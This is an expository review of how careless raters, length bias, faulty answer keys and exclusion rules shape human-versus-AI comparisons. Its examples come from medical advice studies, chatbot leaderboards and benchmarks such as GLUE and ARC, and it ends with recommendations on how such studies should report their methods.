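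So ChatGPT 3.5 beat volunteers on Reddit but lost to professionals doing their job. Better human answers probably explain much of the reversal, but the questions were also harder and more specific. The blinding failed too. The evaluators, who were again coauthors, recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98.6% of the time and may have marked them down for that reason.

Therapists who knew they were competing with ChatGPT received lower average ratings than it did in *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, had a month to respond to short descriptions of couples' problems, with no limit on length. Their colleagues then voted for the best response to each of 18 problems. The research team chose the best of several responses from ChatGPT 4.0. A panel of 830 Americans rated the selected responses on five qualities, such as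 empathy and cultural competence, for a total score between 5 and 35. ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the therapists 26.1.

That is a modest lead, and ChatGPT had an advantage because its prompt included detailed definitions of the qualities of good therapy and an instruction to optimise them. The therapists knew what the study would compare, but Hatch and colleagues do not describe giving them the same definitions. Still, hurried human writing is a poor explanation for this result. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports another result for which that explanation is doubtful, since people rated AI replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

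The medical result may have changed with newer models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians answered representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every criterion, including accuracy. Time pressure therefore doesn't explain the human writers' lower ratings, but they may not have tried as hard as they would for a patient. OpenAI, which sells the model, does not state how long the answers were or what the writers earned.

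### Careful judges who could not tell the difference

Preference studies often ask judges to guess the author as well, and a score near 50% may again mean that they weren't reading. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested Mechanical Turk workers on rephrased Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The study didn't test advice, but it shows how such workers judge competent AI text. The workers identified the human text 50.1% of the time for the introductions, 56.9% for the summaries and 49.9% for the persuasive paragraphs.

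Zhu and colleagues conclude that the workers could not tell the difference. For the summaries this is wrong, because 56.9% of 1,800 judgments is well above chance. For the other two tasks, carelessness may partly explain the result. The researchers replaced answers that took less than 20 seconds, but the two persuasive paragraphs together had almost 490 words, which take about two minutes to read. The median time for that task was just over four minutes, so most workers at least had the page open long enough to read both.

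Clinicians were no better at identifying the author of psychological advice. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used readers' letters to a Swedish newspaper and the replies from psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists employed by the paper. The experts' replies had a median length of 834 words. GPT-4 answered the same letters, and 43 licensed clinicians compared 104 pairs of replies. They identified the author correctly 45% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance (p = .27). They rated GPT-4's replies significantly higher on two of three measures of empathy, and their ratings of scientific quality did not differ significantly.

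The clinicians were almost certainly not clicking at random. In 94% of cases, they preferred the reply they believed an expert had written. Someone who answered both questions at random would do so only half the time, so at most about 13% of the answers can have come from such people, which is too few to hide much ability. However, the sample was only 104 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 55%.

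Motivated people scored near 50%, as in the supervised Turing test in New Zealand, so a similar score from Mechanical Turk workers is weak evidence that they were careless.

An average near 50% can also come from judges who respond strongly to what they read. Hatch and colleagues' panel recognised the therapist's response 56% of the time overall, but 78% of the time for one problem and 33% for another. Roughly 400 people judged each response, so random guessing would have put every figure close to 50%. The panel must have relied on cues that worked for some responses and misled them about others.

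Careful judges also preferred ChatGPT's medical answers. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and asked each to rate one answer from the Reddit exchanges. They kept only the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered who had supposedly written the answer, and could summarise the patient's question. On average, these people rated ChatGPT's answers 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the doctors' answers 2.60.

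The screening removed 41% of the sample, perhaps unevenly. Of those who remained, 978 had been told that a doctor wrote the answer and 476 that a chatbot did. If the two groups started out equal, the checks removed 21% of the first and 62% of the second. This imbalance makes Ruben and colleagues' findings about labels less certain. It affects the comparison between ChatGPT and the doctors less, because similar numbers of people had read an answer by ChatGPT (721) and by a doctor (733).

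### What a hurried judge notices first

A judge can see an answer's length, headings and bullet points before reading it, and these can suggest that the writer made an effort. Fluency is noticeable within a line or two, and ChatGPT 3.5 often opened by saying it was sorry to hear about the problem. A hurried judge could easily rely on these cues alone, much as readers of ChatGPT's poems seem to have favoured whatever was easy to understand.

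A preference for longer answers alone could have produced the result on Reddit. If ChatGPT's answer was always the longer one, 57% of the judgments would have to come from people who chose by length, with the rest split evenly. That is hard to believe of five medical professionals, but less so of an online crowd.

The table compares relative length with the judges' preference.

| Study | Length of AI text relative to human text | What judges favoured |
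|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 4.1 times | AI, in 79% of judgments |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 2.4 times | Doctors |
| Hatch and colleagues | 1.9 times | AI, by 1.6 points on a scale from 5 to 35 |
| Zhu and colleagues, summaries | 1.2 times | AI, in 55% of judgments |
| Zhu and colleagues, introductions | 0.9 times | AI, in 51% of judgments |
| Zhu and colleagues, persuasive paragraphs | 0.9 times | AI, in 51% of judgments |

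Zhu and colleagues had told the models to match the length of the human texts, and the AI's advantage almost disappeared. This is consistent with length swaying judges, but the tasks differed from medical advice in many other ways, and the human texts were already polished. The drug information study is a clear exception to the pattern, since expert evaluators preferred answers less than half as long as ChatGPT's.

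Hatch and colleagues used a language model to score the responses for qualities such as empathy, and tried to adjust those scores, though not the panel's ratings, for length. After they controlled for length and the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, ChatGPT's advantage in empathy fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The adjusted estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 36 responses.

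There is less evidence on formatting. Franke Föyen and colleagues removed bullet points and other obvious signs of AI from GPT-4's replies, and clinicians still rated them at least as highly as the experts' replies. So AI answers can do well without distinctive formatting, but the result doesn't show how much that formatting would have helped.

None of these studies hurried some judges and not others, so they can't show that hurrying makes people favour AI answers. A direct test would show all judges the same pairs of answers and make half of them wait long enough to read both before choosing. Researchers could also keep the paired answers about the same length. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) did this by asking ChatGPT for about as many words as the human had used.

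Careless workers can answer even faster by reading only the labels. When Zhu and colleagues labelled the introductions correctly, workers preferred the human version in 64.8% of judgments. When they swapped the labels, this fell to 31.6%. If a third of the judgments came from workers who read only the labels and always chose "Human Generated", that would explain the whole difference. The remaining workers would then have preferred the human version about 47% of the time, close to the 48.8% in the test without labels. This doesn't prove that anyone ignored the text, because Ruben and colleagues' participants, who had passed their checks, also gave higher ratings to answers they thought a doctor had written.

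### Careless votes on chatbot leaderboards

In crowd votes between chatbots, people judge the answers but don't write any of them. On Chatbot Arena, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), anyone can type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. Visitors vote for one of the answers, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learn which models they were only after voting. The votes determine each model's place on a public leaderboard.

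Visitors aren't paid to vote, so they have no financial reason to rush, but they also have no particular reason to vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated what would happen if some visitors didn't care how they voted. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models, treated the resulting ranking as correct, replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random ones, and tracked three models.

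| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three models moved by five places, in opposite directions, and so swapped order. It may seem odd that random votes could do this, since they should affect all models alike. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score s and assumes that:

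probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If model A beats model B in 60% of votes, A's score is 0.41 higher. Making 10% of the votes random lowers A's win rate to 59% and the gap to 0.36, so on average A stays ahead. The order of models changes because many have nearly equal scores, and chance determines which votes become random and which model each one favors.

Ordinary sampling error probably matters more than random votes. The average model appeared in about 1,700 of the 55,000 votes. Ignoring ties, making 170 of them random would typically move its win rate by about half a percentage point, but a win rate based on 1,700 votes has a standard error of about 1.2 points. A gap of five places in the middle of this ranking therefore meant little even without the random votes. More votes would reduce both problems, and the site had collected over two million by October 2024.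 But collecting more votes wouldn't remove the effect of a shortcut that many voters share, such as choosing the longer answer.

The 10% is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate the real share, and careless votes are hard to recognise because careful people also disagree. They asked four committed computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, with unlimited time. Agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing voters who disagree with the majority would therefore remove many honest ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each voter's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. They also suggest asking voters for a reason, which could discourage careless ones.

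### From "raters chose the AI answer" to "AI gives better advice"

Even a large, sincere preference for AI answers shows that AI gives better advice only if several further premises hold, and critics can dispute each one.

A preference for chatbot answers is meaningful only if judges chose them for their content, and they may instead have gone by length or fluency. Simple inattention is an unlikely cause, because random clicking cannot create a majority for the AI and Ruben and colleagues' participants understood the question well enough to summarise it. A preference for length is harder to rule out. But a longer answer may be better because it contains more, such as a list of symptoms that need hospital care, and judges who prefer it for that reason are responding to its content.

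The human answers must also represent the advice that people would otherwise get, and curt forum replies don't represent a consultation. Collins counters that people tend to compare AI with an ideal doctor, when real doctors vary a great deal. This is a fair point for someone whose only alternative is a forum. For a hospital doctor who can call a drug information service, the right comparison is that service, which did better than ChatGPT 3.5.

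To judge medical advice well, evaluators must notice when it is false. Ayers and colleagues' evaluators could consider accuracy but did not rate it separately. In the drug information study, all three evaluators found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's answers than in the doctors'. Patients may miss such errors. Ruben and colleagues cite a small study in which 17 rheumatology patients rated chatbot and physician answers about equally, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower. The best counterargument is that models have improved since then. OpenAI reports that physicians found fewer failures, including fewer missed warning signs, in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in other physicians', although an independent replication would be more convincing.

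A single written answer may also be an unfair sample of a doctor's advice, because doctors often need to ask a question before they can advise. One Reddit reply that Collins quotes is "Why do you think you have pancreatic cancer?", which is a sensible way to start a conversation but a poor final answer. For this reason, Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information. Chatbots can ask questions too, and OpenAI's panel found that the physicians failed to seek necessary context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did.

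Finally, the preferred answer must leave people better off, but none of these comparisons followed anyone who took the advice. Franke Föyen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety, so AI advice can evidently help. To find out whether it helps more than a clinician's advice, researchers would have to assign patients to one or the other and measure their health afterwards.

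## Human scores on AI benchmarks

Benchmark questions have official answers, so researchers can score people and models without asking anyone which reply they prefer. But the human score still depends on who answers, how much they are paid, how much practice and time they get, and how researchers combine their answers.

The conditions behind human baselines differ widely, even between benchmarks from the same year. For *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural comprehension, American adults on Prolific earned $2 for answering ten questions in June 2026, and each question received 16 to 18 answers. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. The researchers checked the biologists' résumés, monitored their screens and compared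 their submissions with AI answers.

Some human baselines let participants use AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid £15 an hour to 424 Prolific workers with experience of evaluating AI, and let them use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively. They spent about three minutes on each question. Excluding four people for failing attention checks can't have changed the average by more than about one percentage point, but the AI help could have changed it much more.

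### Several human levels from the same answers

Suppose five people answer ten two-option questions, and one of them, Eli, clicks at random.

| Person | Questions answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | All but 10 | 90% |
| Ben | All but 8 and 9 | 80% |
| Cara | All but 9 and 10 | 80% |
| Dan | All but 7, 9 and 10 | 70% |
| Eli | 1, 3, 5, 8 and 10 | 50% |

The average score is 74%. The answer most people gave is right for questions 1 to 8, so the majority score is 80%. Ana has the highest individual score, 90%. At least one person answered each question correctly, so the researchers could also report that people solved 100% of the test. A model that scores 85% is above the average and majority scores but below Ana's.

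Careless answers affect some of these figures more than others. Without Eli, the average rises to 80%, but the best score stays at 90% and the share of questions that someone solved stays at 100%. Majority voting also reduces the effect of careless answers. If attentive people are right 90% of the time on two-option questions and err independently, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. If 20% of the answers are random, individual accuracy falls to 82%, but the majority is still right 96% of the time. But voting lowers the score on questions that most people get wrong. If 40% of people answer correctly, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

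The best person's score partly reflects luck, because the researchers pick that person after seeing the results. If 100 people guess on ten two-option questions, the chance that at least one gets nine or more right is about two in three. The share of questions that at least one person solved has a similar weakness, since it can rise but not fall as more people take part.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They hired crowdworkers, who had to score 65% on 20 practice examples of a task to continue. They kept this threshold low because they only wanted to encourage reasonable effort, and workers could change their practice answers after seeing the correct ones. The main task paid an average of $17 an hour. For each task, five people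 answered each of up to 500 questions, and their majority votes scored 87.1 overall, compared with 83.9 for the best model at the time.

On the questions where all five workers agreed, the human score was 93.7, which is 6.6 points higher than on all questions. Leaving out the other questions removes many that someone answered carelessly, but also many that are hard or ambiguous, so the higher score reflects more than attentiveness. Nangia and Bowman therefore checked how BERT, a leading language model of the period, did on the same questions. Its score rose 3 points, from 80.5 to 83.5, so difficulty probably explains only part of the human gain.

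Carelessness could explain some of the rest, but Nangia and Bowman suspect unclear instructions. The human score rose sharply on the question-matching task, for which they had struggled to write instructions that fitted the official labels. BERT had learned that task from 364,000 labelled examples, while the workers had seen 20. Expertise also mattered. In an earlier study, linguistics PhD students scored 71.3 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, compared with 66.4 for these crowdworkers.

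For six of its tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019), the harder successor to GLUE, paid workers an average of $23.75 an hour and admitted only those who scored at or above the median in training. That rule excludes about half the candidates, even if they all try hard. The human scores on these tasks come from the majority vote of five admitted workers, so a typical individual would probably have scored lower.

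SuperGLUE's other human scores came from earlier papers with different rules. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* points out that workers on one reading task, ReCoRD, earned only $3.60 an hour. They scored 91.7, and the best model later scored 96.4. If careless answers scored zero, it would have taken only about 5% of them to lower a human score of 96.4 to 91.7.

People answered far fewer questions than the models did. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. The human score's 95% margin of error is about six points, so the best model's score of 92.4% was not clearly higher.

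### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The test-taker has to draw the answer, which random clicking would almost never produce, so a careless attempt lowers the average score more than it would on a four-option test.

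*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) recruited Mechanical Turk workers through CloudResearch, and 946 of them worked on ARC's harder public set. They earned $10 for five puzzles, which took about 29 minutes on average, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. With three tries at each puzzle, they solved 64.2% on average, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried each.

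About a quarter of these workers quit early, leaving 13.3% of the expected results missing. Counting every missing result as a failure lowers the average to 55.9%, and counting them all as successes raises it to 68.9%. LeGris and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the two figures bound the effect that dropouts could have on the average.

Low effort among people who did answer could matter more. One worker in six (16.7%) solved nothing. Removing all of them would raise the average to roughly 77%, if they attempted as many puzzles as the others did. That figure would be too high, because some of them surely tried and failed. Their wrong answers alone aren't enough to tell which ones tried. About 5% of all wrong answers were copies of the grid in the question, which a worker could make with one button, but an honest first guess might look the same.

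Whether AI had matched people on the ARC puzzles depended on which human score was used. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a private set of the puzzles in late 2024, or 88% with far more computing power. Both scores were above the crowdworkers' average but below the 97% and 98% that two people scored when they tested the original private puzzles. The model, the crowdworkers and the two testers were not all given the same puzzles, and the crowdworkers' public set was generally easier.

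The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, then tested people in person for a harder version. The 407 participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. *ARC-AGI-2* reports four different levels of human performance.

| What the researchers counted | Human level |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts, including at puzzles they later dropped | 62% |
| Share of attempted puzzles that the average person solved | 66% |
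| Average share of people who solved each item in the final version | 75% |
| Final puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so the 62% includes attempts by people who glanced at a puzzle and moved on. The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers dropped any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved.

For *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions. It tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco for similar pay, although its later account, *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, gives 458. The researchers excluded sessions in which people raced through the games and abandoned the hard ones, because they thought these people had misunderstood the payment rules. But with a $5 bonus for each solved game and only 90 minutes to play, giving up on a hard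 game can be a sensible way to earn more.

ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each one. According to its figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, players finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The two-person rule is fairly lenient. A game that only one person in five can finish would still pass 62% of the time if ten people tried it.

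The published results allow a rough check on the effect of low effort. In the five public games with exactly ten players each, players finished 28 of 50 attempts (56%). In seven attempts, the player never completed the first level, which the designers had made easy as a tutorial. Without those seven, the success rate would be 65%, though some of those players may have been confused rather than careless.

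People who give up don't lower the standard for AI, because the official score compares a model only with people who completed the level. The score for each level is the human number of actions divided by the model's, squared. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 60 and 90 actions, and a model takes 40. The model scores (24 ÷ 40)², or 36%, against the second-best person and (30 ÷ 40)², or 56%, against the median person. ARC Prize switched from the second-best person to the median on April 14, 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It also raised the cap on each level's score, and the two changes together added only about half a percentage point to scores.

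### When the official answer is wrong

A person can also lose points for a correct answer when the answer key is wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reproduces a question about whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is "true". A careful reader would be marked wrong, while someone clicking at random would have a 50% chance of being marked right.

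*On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares the official labels in ten benchmark tasks with people's judgments. The tasks cover subjects such as irony, morality and what other people believe. The study took 30 questions from each task and asked 240 Prolific workers to rate the possible answers on sliders. On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official label, but on 27% of the questions fewer than half did. A revised version of the study covers nine of the tasks and 117 workers. Agreement in that version averaged 69.7%, ranging from 45% on whether a comment is supportive to 88% on simple ethical questions.

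Carelessness may account for some of this disagreement, since Ying and colleagues recommend attention checks but report none of their own. It probably doesn't account for most of it. At most about 24% of the answers to the ethical questions could have been random, even if attentive people agreed with every label. If the share of random answers was just as high on the task of recognising dark humour, where agreement was 73%, attentive people would have agreed with only about 80% of those labels. This estimate is rough, because an average of only 13 people judged each task.

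Random answers also don't easily explain why most participants disagreed with some of the benchmark's labels. For example, the benchmark labels the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but most participants considered it supportive. A careful reader without the context would probably agree with them.

Some questions have no single right answer. One is whether "Life is good. Maybe you should try getting one" is ironic. The official answer is yes, but participants split between the two ends of the scale. Ying and colleagues found that people on opposite sides of such questions were often confident, and they take this as a sign of real differences in interpretation. The ambiguity of the remark is better evidence of such differences. Confidence alone is weak evidence, because Sarna and colleagues found that inattentive participants were more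 confident than attentive ones.

The 45% agreement on supportive comments is less alarming than Ying and colleagues suggest, because it is above chance. The task has three options, so by their own method chance is 33%. They describe the 45% as below chance because their table gives chance as 50%.

*Capturing human categorization of natural images* gives stronger evidence because the researchers did check attention. They had 2,570 Mechanical Turk workers sort small, blurry photographs into ten categories. Workers had to score 75% in practice and saw an obvious image after every 20 trials. The researchers removed the 14 people who did badly on these checks. The rest chose the official label 95% of the time on average, but agreement for individual images ranged from 0% to 100%. About 50 people judged each image, so if they had all clicked at random, about five would have chosen the official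 label. When nobody chose it, the likely explanation is a wrong label or a misleading picture.

Faulty labels can also make a model look superhuman. A model trained on similar examples may learn the same mistakes, but people taking the test have no way to learn them. If 10% of the labels on a two-option test are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a model that has learned the errors could score 100%.

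### What people can do and what they usually do

Researchers disagree about whether a baseline should measure people's capability or their typical performance. LeGris and colleagues report both for ARC. They describe their 64.2% as what a Mechanical Turk worker will typically score at that rate of pay, and treat the 98.8% as evidence of what people can do. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to both people and AI models, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the solver understood the puzzle.

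The main argument for measuring capability is that a typical score depends on circumstances unrelated to human ability. LeGris and colleagues expect that different pay or time pressure could have changed the average human score they measured. It also seems unfair to test people under mediocre conditions when developers work hard to get the best out of a model. One AI system in their comparison generated about 8,000 candidate programs and chose its answers by voting among them. And if well-paid, rested people can beat a model, it is wrong to say the model exceeds human ability.

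On the other hand, an employer deciding whether to use a model needs to know how well staff usually do the work, including the mistakes they make when tired. Capability is also hard to measure, because more people, time or attempts can always raise it. ARC-AGI-3's human score of 100% combines the successes of hundreds of people, who each tried about nine games, so comparing it with one model's score is like comparing a group with an individual.

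Typical performance is the better standard for many practical decisions. Even then, a baseline should include careless answers only if people would be equally careless in the situation the claim is about, as they may be when scrolling through a news feed. Errors made by someone skimming questions for $2 are weak evidence of how often a professional makes mistakes at work.

### How much a better baseline would change

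AI models now match or exceed expert performance on many tests. As a result, a better human baseline more often changes the estimate of when a model overtook people, and by how much, than the conclusion that it did.

The gap between human and AI scores can close quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so with a standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game, which let it keep only its own notes. With a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%. Changing the harness made a difference of 37 points, far more than changing the human baseline had.

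In the second setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Low effort by the human players could explain this lead only if the median person who finished a level had wasted about half of their actions. That is hard to believe because players earned a bonus for each game they solved, though some may well have played less efficiently than they could have.

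The human baseline can have a larger effect on the date when models appear to overtake people if models improve more slowly on the test. If model scores rise ten points a year and careless answers have lowered the human score from 90% to 77%, as in the earlier four-option example, models will appear to overtake people about 16 months too early. That error matters to anyone using the date to estimate how fast AI is improving, even if models passed 90% long ago.

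## What a report of a human comparison should contain

Readers can judge how much carelessness affected a human baseline only if the researchers publish enough about how they collected it. Several reporting standards cover human participants but require little information about whether those participants paid attention.

### What existing standards require

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The table gives its rules on human baselines.

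| Topic | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | Summary of human performance | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing these statistics, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, time spent on a typical question, and problems such as poor motivation |
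| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the model's score | Details supporting the reason, and the limits of the alternative |

McCaslin and colleagues want these details partly because a poorly motivated sample can produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Their invented example of a good report describes 15 experts who earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. They average 7.5 minutes per question, and 14 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. The times are better evidence of effort than the ratings, because someone who rushed can still claim to have tried hard.

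Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were at best partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusions. The assessment involved some subjective judgment, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute their findings.

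The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. They note that the comparison on a virology test was uneven, because the experts had to select every correct answer while Gemini had to pick only one. That difference can matter a lot, since o3 scored 59% on an early version of the single-answer test and 44% on the version that required every correct answer. A human score can therefore mislead readers unless the report also describes how the humans' test differed from the model's.

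Reed and colleagues have the impression that such reports have become more detailed. Researchers also keep proposing new standards. *Frontier Lag* (2026) presents one for academic studies that test off-the-shelf models, because existing medical guidelines cover related types of study, such as clinical trials and tests of diagnostic accuracy, rather than this one.

*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is a reporting form for studies in which people judge AI-written text. Researchers use it to record whether they registered the design in advance, how they recruited and trained the evaluators, which quality checks they used, what the evaluators saw on screen, and how well the evaluators agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers.

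Belz and Thomson revised the form partly because of experience with ReproNLP, a series of projects in which teams repeat published evaluations to see whether they get the same results. In *Human eval*, a blog post about the 2024 round, Reiter concludes that participants must understand the task as well as take it seriously. In one repeated study, people judged whether definitions were fluent, and they disagreed about "see etchplain" as a definition of "etchplain", which is useless but could still count as fluent. In another, people counted redundancies, and it was unclear whether a repeated phrase counted as one, two or three.

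Answers from participants who misunderstand a question can look like random clicking, but an attention check would not reveal the problem because these participants are reading carefully. Better instructions don't always help either, and one team that gave its participants a clearer definition of fluency found that it had little effect. Reiter recommends a pilot study to find such problems before the main study. Readers also need the exact wording of the question to see what a careful participant might have misunderstood.

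A team could complete either form and still leave readers unable to tell how attentive the participants were. STREAM requires researchers to mention signs of poor motivation only if they noticed any, so a team that never looked for them has nothing to report. Belz and Thomson ask about quality checks but not how many people failed them, and they tell researchers to leave excluded evaluators out of the total. They also ask whether evaluators were paid, but not how much. Neither standard requires results that include the excluded people.

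### What readers need to know

A report should name the platform where participants were recruited, because careless answers are far more common on some online platforms than on others. It should also give the recruitment date, any filters, the number of people who started and the number who finished, and participants' typical hourly pay. If there was a bonus for accuracy, the report should state how much each extra correct answer was worth, which was only pennies in the deepfake study.

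An average time can hide a lot of careless responding. Suppose a pair of texts takes 90 seconds to read. If eight people spend 20 seconds on it and two leave the page open for ten minutes, the average is 136 seconds, although most of them cannot have read both texts. The median is 20 seconds, well below the time needed to read the pair.

A report should give the wording of each attention check, the chance of passing it by guessing, and the number of people who failed it. "All participants passed the attention checks" could mean that nobody failed, or that the researchers removed the 40% of the sample who failed and described only the rest.

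Researchers should set the exclusion rule before they see the results, so that they cannot pick one that gives the answer they want. This takes little extra work. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) points out that researchers can answer most of the questions on the original version of Belz and Thomson's form before the study, including those on sample size and quality checks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites a similar protocol, Prep-eval, for registering AI evaluations in advance.

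The exclusion rule should test whether people read the material, not whether they are good at the task. A rule that removes people for low skill will make people in general look more skilled than they are.

The report should give the results with and without exclusions, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the exclusion rule. If both versions lead to the same conclusion, readers have little reason to argue about who should have been excluded. The report should also give the number of people the rule removed from each group, because uneven losses can create a difference between groups that started out alike.

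If researchers find no difference, readers need the result of an easy comparison, like the one with ELIZA in the Turing test. They also need the spread of individual scores. An average of 50% could mean that everyone guessed, or that half the participants scored 80% and the other half 20%. To tell these apart, readers need to know how many questions each person answered. On 20 two-option questions, someone who guesses scores between 8 and 12 about three-quarters of the time, so a large group scoring 4 or 16 would suggest that people were responding to something in the texts.

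Researchers should report whether they allowed participants to use AI and how they enforced that rule. Sehgal and colleagues' study of Prolific submissions showed that a ban alone is weak protection.

Finally, a claim that people cannot tell the difference needs an equivalence test, with a margin that the researchers set in advance and adjust for careless answers.

### Selecting workers before the study

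Testing workers beforehand can save money otherwise wasted on careless answers, but it changes whom the results describe. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, all with approval rates of at least 99%. The workers learned to judge summaries of articles on six qualities, such as grammar and faithfulness to the article, and then judged three summaries. An attention check told them to ignore the task and select particular answers, and 62 failed it. The test paid about $2 an hour, so some of those who failed may not have thought it worth the effort.

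Only 26 workers passed the check and made at most one mistake, by the researchers' ratings. They then received a longer task of about an hour, and 12 finished it. Eight of those 12 completed the main task, rating how much information pairs of summaries had in common.

Agreement among the eight selected workers was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 among 276 unselected workers. Keeping only the unselected workers who had finished at least three tasks and spent long enough to read the texts hardly changed their agreement, so rushing was probably not the main cause of the difference. Eight workers from CloudResearch, which does its own screening, reached 0.51.

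High agreement didn't guarantee that the workers were right. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' ratings correlated at only 0.03 with those of experts, while GPT-4's correlated at 0.83. The workers' result is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is about as wide as one would expect from ten independent ratings rather than 50. Still, people can easily agree because they took the same shortcut or misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

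This kind of selection makes more sense for labelling data than for measuring what people can usually do. The eight workers were 4% of those who started, and Zhang, Mille and colleagues had chosen them partly because their answers matched the researchers' own. A baseline from such a group could represent trained, persistent workers, but not people in general.

### How many people should judge each item

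AI researchers often collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the most common answer. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked whether it would be better to spend the same money on more ratings per item for fewer items. They fitted a simulation to five real datasets and used it to generate answers from human raters and two models, one that answered as the people did and one with some noise added. They looked for the smallest number of ratings that could reliably show which model was closer to the people.

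The best design depended on the comparison. For social media comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, comparing the most common answers needed 2,500 ratings and worked best with one rater per comment. Comparing the full split of answers needed only 1,000 ratings and worked best with 120 raters per comment. The most common answer is the same whether people split 51–49 or 99–1, so extra raters add little to it, but they add much more when the split matters.

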